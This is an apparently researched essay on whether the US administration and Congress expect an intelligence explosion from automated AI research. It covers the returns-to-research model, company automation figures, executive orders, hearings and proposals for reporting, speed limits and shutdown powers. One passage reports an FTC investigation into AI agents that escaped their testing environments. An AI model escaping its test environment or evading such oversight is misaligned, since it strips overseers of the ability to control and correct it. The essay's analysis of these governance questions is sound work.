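# Do governments expect an intelligence explosion, and what changes how they see technological risk?

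## What is an intelligence explosion, and what counts as anticipating one?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Building an AI system takes research and engineering, which are intellectual work that a capable enough AI system could also do. When AI systems take over this work from people, specialists call it the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D). A loop might follow in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Specialists call this loop recursive self-improvement.

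Researchers disagree about whether the loop would keep accelerating or produce steady progress, and some reject the idea of an explosion altogether. If it did keep accelerating, it could lead within months to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Legislatures and ministries rarely work that fast. It is hard to find out whether they expect an explosion, because officials may mention the possibility without believing in it, and even those who believe in it may not act.

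### From Good's argument to the 2026 version

The argument goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this proviso, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it. Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that the machine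 would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. It did not, and failed forecasts like this are one reason sceptical officials doubt such predictions.

In Good's version, an intelligence explosion begins only after a machine outperforms people at everything, while the modern version requires only AI that can do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest statement of the modern version so far. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of its rival Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code in an AI system, because developers can use better software for further research almost at once, whereas better chips take years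 of manufacturing and construction.

### How the loop would work

Today a few thousand people do the research at the leading AI companies. An AI system that matched them could run in many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error either way. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one benchmark of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

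This workforce then looks for improvements in AI software. Some improvements let a system run on less computing power, so the same computers can host more copies. Others make each copy a better researcher. Both kinds increase the effective workforce without new chips, and the larger workforce then finds the next improvements. Older technologies have had similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the work, which weakened the effect. As AI takes over a growing share of AI research, each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

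Good ideas also get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already treated the intelligence explosion as a problem about growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement each improvement in thinking makes possible. Chan and colleagues measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. Under full automation, software that is twice as good amounts to a workforce twice as large. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of the workforce produces less than one doubling of quality, so progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of the workforce produces more than one doubling of quality, and progress accelerates for as long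 as *r* stays above 1.

The algebra is short. Let *A* stand for software quality and *E* for effective research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ reflects how much additional labour speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. With full automation *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* equals a constant times A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, and *r* is λ divided by β.

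In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on AI progress to produce central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the underlying values to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency. The second then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

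### How far to trust the estimate

That example holds only if *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress. If the same series continued indefinitely, it would add up to about 19 months, with infinitely many doublings in the last two months. Chan and colleagues concede that the model breaks down at this extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware has a maximum speed, and *r* must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

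The current value of *r* is also uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three the data are compatible with progress that fades. The data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low.

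Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. Another is computing power, or compute, which researchers need to test ideas by running experiments. It is unknown whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. The supply of data raises a similar problem. By one projection, internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress, though in mathematics and coding AI systems can learn from their own checked attempts. The third friction is that tasks that resist automation could hold up everything else, but Chan and colleagues have only theoretical results on this, not measurements. Finally, some processes take time. A large training run can last three months or more, however capable the people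 or machines that planned it.

The mechanism is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that the possibility deserves urgent attention, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that one will happen. A government could accept every step of their argument and still think an explosion less likely than not.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

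The subject has become pressing because the first step of the mechanism is under way. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show outsiders how much AI R&D is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July, had Claude examine how staff and AI carried them out, and had separate Claude models grade how automated the work was. More than 90% of the work reached the level of "AI collaborates" or higher, but none of it was fully autonomous.

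Anthropic was thus using its own models to grade its own models. A share of tasks also doesn't measure speed, because the tasks left to people may be the slow ones. In the earlier *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But it said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. People at the company still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

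OpenAI's research organisation was also using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work by mid-August, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

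### Where the question about governments comes from

People asked how leaders would respond long before any such figures existed. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". He credited the case for hope largely to the researcher Carl Shulman. It held that visible signals would probably precede powerful AI, and that leaders tend to take precautions once they see signals, as they did with asteroids. Leaders' own lives would also be at stake. Muehlhauser was not persuaded. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, his answer was "probably not".

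MIRI then asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to look for precedents for how policymakers might handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that would make a historical case informative, including an unpredictable date, little prior experience of the danger, a need for global coordination and strong personal incentives for policymakers to get it right. Sinick found climate change a poor comparison because most of the harm falls on poor people far from the decision-makers. The 2008 financial crisis was a better one. It hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it, and some had dismissed a warning from Brooksley Born, a US financial regulator, about excessive borrowing. Sinick took this as a small but real reason for concern. The ozone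 layer looked like a possible success, but he had read only the first hundred pages of one book about it. MIRI described the findings as too preliminary for confident conclusions, so they are mainly useful as a list of cases to examine.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider public. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treated the speed of an intelligence explosion as the effort applied to improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which is similar to the later work on *r*. He also thought that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to an intelligence explosion, though this depends on them noticing it.

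By 2021, it seemed to some observers that governments had not anticipated an intelligence explosion. A contributor to an online forum pointed out that several companies were openly trying to build AGI and that governments treated them like any other exciting technology firm, whereas a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would have drawn attention at once. He suggested that officials might take the claims for marketing. One reply compared AGI with Mars colonies and cheap fusion power, arguing that governments deal with the parts of such plans that look real and ignore the rest. It added that after decades of disappointment over fusion, officials might not admit to believing in it for fear of looking foolish. Muehlhauser had asked whether leaders would be competent, but the forum's contributors were asking whether leaders believed any of the claims about AGI, and none of them had a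 way to tell.

Muehlhauser's case for hope has also become weaker, because the signals that were supposed to alert leaders might reach only the AI companies' own staff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from companies, government and universities. It warns that AI development could accelerate greatly in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them.

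### Four grades of anticipation

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is unaware of the possibility of an intelligence explosion, doesn't believe in it, or is embarrassed to discuss it. It helps to distinguish four levels of anticipation: naming the possibility, expecting it, planning for it, and acting on the plan.

A minister who tells parliament that AI may one day design its own successors has named the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Doing so is easy and does not bind anyone else, just as Born's warning did not bind her colleagues. Expecting an intelligence explosion means considering it likely enough to give odds or a date, as an intelligence agency might in a formal estimate. OpenAI has set a target date of March 2028, though for an automated researcher rather than an intelligence explosion.

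Planning means deciding in advance who will do what, for example by writing a procedure for loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Without a plan, institutions follow their ordinary timetables. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what institutions would have to do if a century of technological progress happened within a decade, uses an example from the Covid-19 pandemic to show how fixed schedules fall behind events. A key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

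Acting on a risk means spending money, passing laws or using powers to address it. The United States acted on smallpox when it spent about $100 million on routine vaccination in 1968. For an intelligence explosion, a comparable step would be a law requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their own research. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with advanced models, but Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI R&D inside companies or do not specify what to measure. The three measures therefore count as action on AI risk, but they are only weak evidence that anyone who voted for them expected an explosion.

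Chan and colleagues' recommendations show what stronger evidence would look like. They set policymakers three priorities, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, addresses to heads of government among others:

- Obtain visibility into the automation of AI R&D, through mandatory reporting and auditors who work inside the companies, much as resident inspectors work at American nuclear plants.
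- Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as safety conditions for continued development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the option to shut down particular experiments, and methods for verifying international agreements.
- Prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans, defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, and safeguards against the abuse of AI by governments themselves.

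The evidence for each grade comes in different forms. A speech shows what a leader thinks voters, investors or a rival state should hear. A private belief may be more sincere, but it usually comes to light through memoirs, leaks or the recollections of people who wanted to persuade the leader, and it may never have influenced a decision. A budget line is hard to fake, but the motive behind it is easy to misread. Money for data centres can come from hopes of economic growth or from fear of China, and a legislator can vote for it without having heard of recursive self-improvement. Silence is also ambiguous, because it may only mean that someone hasn't come across the idea. Toner and colleagues describe it as widespread at the leading companies and "almost unheard of" in many other circles.

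Someone can expect powerful AI without expecting progress to accelerate, and confusing the two is the most common misreading. AI progress has been fast but fairly steady for several years, and a few more years at the same rate would produce very capable systems without any explosion. Someone who thinks *r* is below 1, or that compute will be the bottleneck, can still consistently expect AI to transform armies and labour markets. Experts are divided. Participants in the Georgetown workshop with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards far-reaching automation or a much earlier plateau, although most agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of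 AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. The sample leaned towards people who already worked on the subject, and 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

A government that expects steady progress can legislate as problems appear, but one that expects an explosion has to decide beforehand who may order a halt and on what evidence, because it will not have time to do so later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

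## Does the US administration expect an intelligence explosion?

The companies that have gone furthest in automating AI R&D are American, so the US government would probably face an intelligence explosion first, and it has more power than any other government to slow or steer one. President Donald Trump and his officials have talked about AI often since he returned to office in January 2025, mostly as a race against China that the United States has to win. They have said much less about AI systems that build better AI systems. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, dismissed the idea in 2025.

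### From Biden's advisers to the AI Action Plan

Some officials in the Biden administration expected AGI soon. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's term. He disliked the term AGI but accepted that it fitted. This puts Buchanan at the second grade of anticipation, expecting, with a rough date. But he was predicting AGI rather than an intelligence explosion, and he had left office and no longer spoke for the government.

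Biden's government came closer to the mechanism in a national security memorandum of October 2024. Biden instructed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, the most capable models of the time. The institute was to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities. Automated model development is the first step of the loop, and giving an agency the job of looking for it is planning on a small scale. The wording suggests the government worried more about dangerous models multiplying than about years of progress arriving within months.

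Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order that set a different aim for US policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave a group of his advisers, including Sacks, 180 days to write an action plan. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, compared AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening together, and asked the government to test frontier models for national security risks. Those would be enormous effects, but the plan argued for moving fast because of competition between countries, not because AI might speed up AI research.

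A few weeks later, in August 2025, Sacks wrote on the social network X that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong. He summarised them as predicting that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He replied that the leading models performed similarly and that the companies kept overtaking one another. Sacks thus acknowledged the idea of an intelligence explosion but clearly did not expect one. His evidence bears mainly on whether one company will pull far ahead of the rest, since several companies could accelerate side by side. The evidence is also old, and there was hardly any AI self-improvement for him to observe at the time, given that Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 by the company's own estimate.

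In another order that December, the White House's *ENSURING A NATIONAL POLICY FRAMEWORK FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025), Trump described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The same month he signed the defence act for fiscal 2026, in which Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI and propose how the armed forces should adopt and govern such systems. Its report to Congress is not due until 31 January 2027. The committee is a step towards planning, but the requirement came from Congress rather than the administration, and the committee could study AGI without considering acceleration.

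### The "hoax" posts

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), his reasons included "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" and a cyberattack by OpenAI's models in July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that a slower pace would be worth the downsides. The argument Trump answered two days later was therefore partly about recursive self-improvement.

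Trump responded with a series of social media posts. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change. He said a slowdown would please only China. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Huang put him on speakerphone and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

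These remarks are about whether AI will seize power or kill people. Someone could agree with Trump on that and still expect AI to speed up its own development. He did not respond to Amodei's point about AI building AI, so the posts are poor evidence of whether he expects acceleration. Trump also concedes more danger than the word "hoax" implies. As ABC News noted, he credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which would have been unnecessary if the technology were harmless.

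Ignorance can't explain the posts either. Trump had met Altman the week before on the margins of a Republican convention in Dallas, and Altman's company has a public target date for an automated AI researcher. Basu suggests that the reason was political, and that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety warnings, like the Russia investigation and his impeachments, as attempts to take something from him. If that is right, his judgement of the warnings depended on who was making them and what he stood to lose, and very little on the technical argument.

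He took the same position at the United Nations on 22 September, where he promised to encourage AI and announced that US documents would call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control it. On 24 September, before a White House summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping, he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

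Within two weeks of calling the danger a hoax, Trump agreed to discuss it with his main rival. Xi urged safeguards at their summit (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and the two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither the remark nor the agreement required a view on how fast AI might improve.

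### A new name for AI

On 29 September Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that changes the government's vocabulary, though its title reads like a forecast. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws keep their wording, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November.

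No system yet amounts to superintelligence as researchers use the word, but the federal term covers whatever agencies used to call AI. US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters. Federal documents may now use the same name for a spam filter and a machine that could outthink every scientist. The order therefore doesn't count as even a mention of a possible intelligence explosion, and it makes later statements harder to interpret. In early November, Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). He might have been welcoming machines smarter than people, but more probably he was just supporting the AI industry, since he also offered to work with states that wanted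 to expand the technology.

Trump signed the order after a White House meeting with technology executives, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a separate safety accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. The accord is one page long and sets no penalties or timeline.

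### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on his own social network. He named four people to lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Vance, at least, knows the idea of an intelligence explosion, since he has said he read "AI 2027", a scenario that describes one.

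The Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and others. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It cannot compel companies to act, but its members have powers in their ordinary jobs that may matter more. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that had escaped from their testing environments.

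Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the group would work for 120 days before making recommendations to the president, which would be until about the beginning of February 2027 if counted from early October. Kupor told her that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. He argued against detailed rules, because they would assume "a static set of knowledge" and could have unintended consequences. He and other officials put more trust in outside auditors and in reports to company boards, since companies that mislead their investors can face serious penalties under securities law.

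Kupor argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, so the government should keep its options open. A government that expected an explosion might start from the same belief but conclude that it had to settle in advance who may order a halt. Kupor's approach suits an official who expects fast but fairly steady progress, and so does the timetable. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, a 120-day review would fit within the first doubling of software quality but would be far too slow by the ninth.

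The administration has not presented the Force, a plan for making AI policy, as preparation for an intelligence explosion. Auditors and board reports could reveal how far a company has automated its own research, if someone asked for that information to be included.

### The factions and the change of staff

Clayton also became the president's new "AI czar", an informal title for the official who coordinates AI policy across departments. David Sacks held that position for the first year of Trump's term. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks then left the White House but remains an outside adviser with direct access to the president and co-chairs his council on science. Sacks also co-hosts "All-In", a podcast by technology investors. Another host, David Friedberg, sits on the science council too, and a third, Chamath Palihapitiya, was talked about as a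 candidate for czar before Trump chose Clayton, an intelligence chief with no such ties to the podcast.

Curi described two camps within the government. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put their top models through these reviews by October. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Kupor described the common aim as "we need to win" and denied that there was "daylight" between the president and anyone else.

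The camps had already fought over the length of those reviews. After Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed the White House in May, officials considered a 90-day review before release. According to Basu, Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in frontier AI and that China would use the time to catch up. Trump's June 2026 order allowed 30 days and made participation voluntary. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured both concessions (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May, saying he did not want to get "in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026).

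Both camps accept that the US is in a race with China. In November Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He and Sacks disagree about how much checking the country can do without falling behind. The checks Bessent supports happen when a company is about to release a model, but an intelligence explosion could begin earlier, inside a company, with models it has not offered to anyone.

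### "Too super", and the talks with Xi

In the autumn Trump also began to express some unease. On 15 October the Russian state broadcaster RT reported, in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), that he had called for AI not to become "too super". A close variant, "It may be too super", is in the title of a 21 November essay, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Trump was evidently saying something like this in October, though the remark is often dated to November. It concerns how capable AI might become, so it is more relevant here than anything in the "hoax" posts. But it is also half a joke about a name he chose himself, and he gave no odds or date, so at most he was pointing out a danger.

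Trump met Xi again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asian and Pacific economies. That day Trump still opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as quoted by jacquesthibs. An agreement between two countries is compatible with opposing global rules, but it is a change from September, when Trump expected no guardrails to come from his talks with Xi.

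Only Bessent gave any detail. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, Ordoñez (2026) found little of substance in the president's press conference beyond a joint statement on unity over some issues. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

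Keeping a person in charge of a missile launch addresses one kind of loss of control, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic, OpenAI or a Chinese company lets AI systems run its research. If the guardrails come to cover AI-run research at all, the administration will have moved towards planning for an intelligence explosion. The two presidents' next chance to say more is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

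### Official documents on AI that improves AI

The Biden memorandum is the clearest official American text on AI that builds AI. The policy statements in Trump's orders concern other matters. The January 2025 order is about dominance and the December 2025 order is about a race. The June 2026 order, in the Federal Register (2026), commits the government to promoting AI innovation, hardening computer systems against attack and protecting American inventions from theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the order treats AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. All these concerns would make sense whether or not AI progress accelerated. If it did, thieves would have even more reason to steal a model that could do research.

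### Three readings of the record

It is plausible that Sacks does not believe AI progress could accelerate, and his August 2025 post supports this, at least as of that date. The word "hoax" does not prove that others in the White House share this view. Sacks and Kupor both argue against regulation because AI changes so quickly, and they would not call three months an eternity if they thought progress was slow. But their remarks fit fast, steady progress as well as they fit an explosion.

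In public, Trump and his advisers make a case for AI based on investment, data centres, the stock market and staying ahead. Basu calls Trump an AI "accelerationist", and an order that inaugurates an era of super intelligence sounds enthusiastic about AI progress accelerating. But an accelerationist wants people to build AI quickly, whether or not AI later speeds up its own development. To support the view that the administration expects and welcomes such a speed-up, an official would have to argue that automated research will multiply the American lead and that the country must therefore reach it before China does.

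Policy on computer chips is a better test, because it costs money. If AI systems can do research, the chips that run them supply research labour, so a government that expected an intelligence explosion would be very reluctant to sell those chips to its rival. The administration still licenses sales to China of the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier chip, although he said Chinese companies had ordered few. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on more advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ordinary commercial and military rivalry is enough to explain this mix of licences and restrictions.

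The record suggests that the administration has no single belief about an intelligence explosion. That would explain why officials considered a 90-day review and settled for 30, why the Force includes people from both camps, and why Trump's position on guardrails changed between September and November. But the quarrel that Curi and Basu describe is about oversight. Bessent can favour reviews because he fears cyberattacks, and Sacks can oppose them because he fears China, without either having decided whether AI will speed up its own development. Some officials may hold firmer views in private, as Buchanan did. In public, the administration has acted on cyberattacks and made a promise about military AI, but it has only named an intelligence explosion as a possibility. That could change if the Force recommends requiring companies to report how much of their research AI now does.

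## Do legislators expect an intelligence explosion?

A few members of Congress have described an intelligence explosion more precisely than Trump or his advisers have publicly. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, has written to the administration about AI systems that would make "rapid and self-reinforcing improvements", and two House members have introduced a bill to monitor AI's ability to do this. But most legislators who worry about advanced AI are thinking of cyberattacks, China or a superintelligence that nobody can control. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on self-improving AI.

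### Scoring every member of Congress

A contributor to an online forum has tried to measure opinion on AI across Congress. For a few hundred dollars, the contributor had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on the subject. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they feared for humanity's survival, and how far competition with China shaped their views.

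Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. They were ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, so there was no clear partisan split in awareness. But most of the members who worried most about human survival were Democrats. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 other members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most members' statements mentioned China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

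GPT-4o seems to have scored members generously. In the quotations given for them, Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, compares winning "the war for AI" to holding the world's reserve currency, and Eric Burlison of Missouri calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies. Someone who had never heard of AGI could say either. The contributor checked the published quotations against their sources and found the scores reasonable but noisy. The method also misses beliefs that members have not stated publicly, and the statements predate the events of mid-2026, so the count of 20 is better read as a baseline than as a current figure.

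The scores also measured belief in AGI, and someone can believe in AGI while expecting steady progress. Only one of the published quotations from the 20 or so members mentions the automation of AI R&D. In it, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, called for investment in ways to oversee that automation. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, came closest to giving odds. He said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was worth taking seriously, but he was illustrating a point about caution and was not talking about AI progress accelerating.

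### The China committee's hearing of June 2025

Moran had raised automated research on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), opens with the chairman, John Moolenaar, comparing AI to the space race. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the army was a form of AGI, and announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He did not want anyone to release AGI until it was known to be safe, but a rule about release would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

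One witness, Mark Beall, was a former Pentagon official who worked for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. He told the committee that the United States was in a commercial and military race with China and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter report on the hearing, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Moran asked about the risks of automated AI R&D.

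According to Transformer, a hearing like this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. The hearing was still mostly about superintelligence and China, with Moran's question as the exception. The members were also reacting to witnesses who had come to warn them, and members can ask questions at a hearing without committing to anything.

### The letters of 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, had given Congress a more concrete reason for alarm. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, and imagined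 the house on fire ten years later. Other fears ranged from pornographic deepfakes to AI's energy use. Nobody in that account mentioned AI that improves itself, and Frost's ten years would be a slow timeline for an intelligence explosion.

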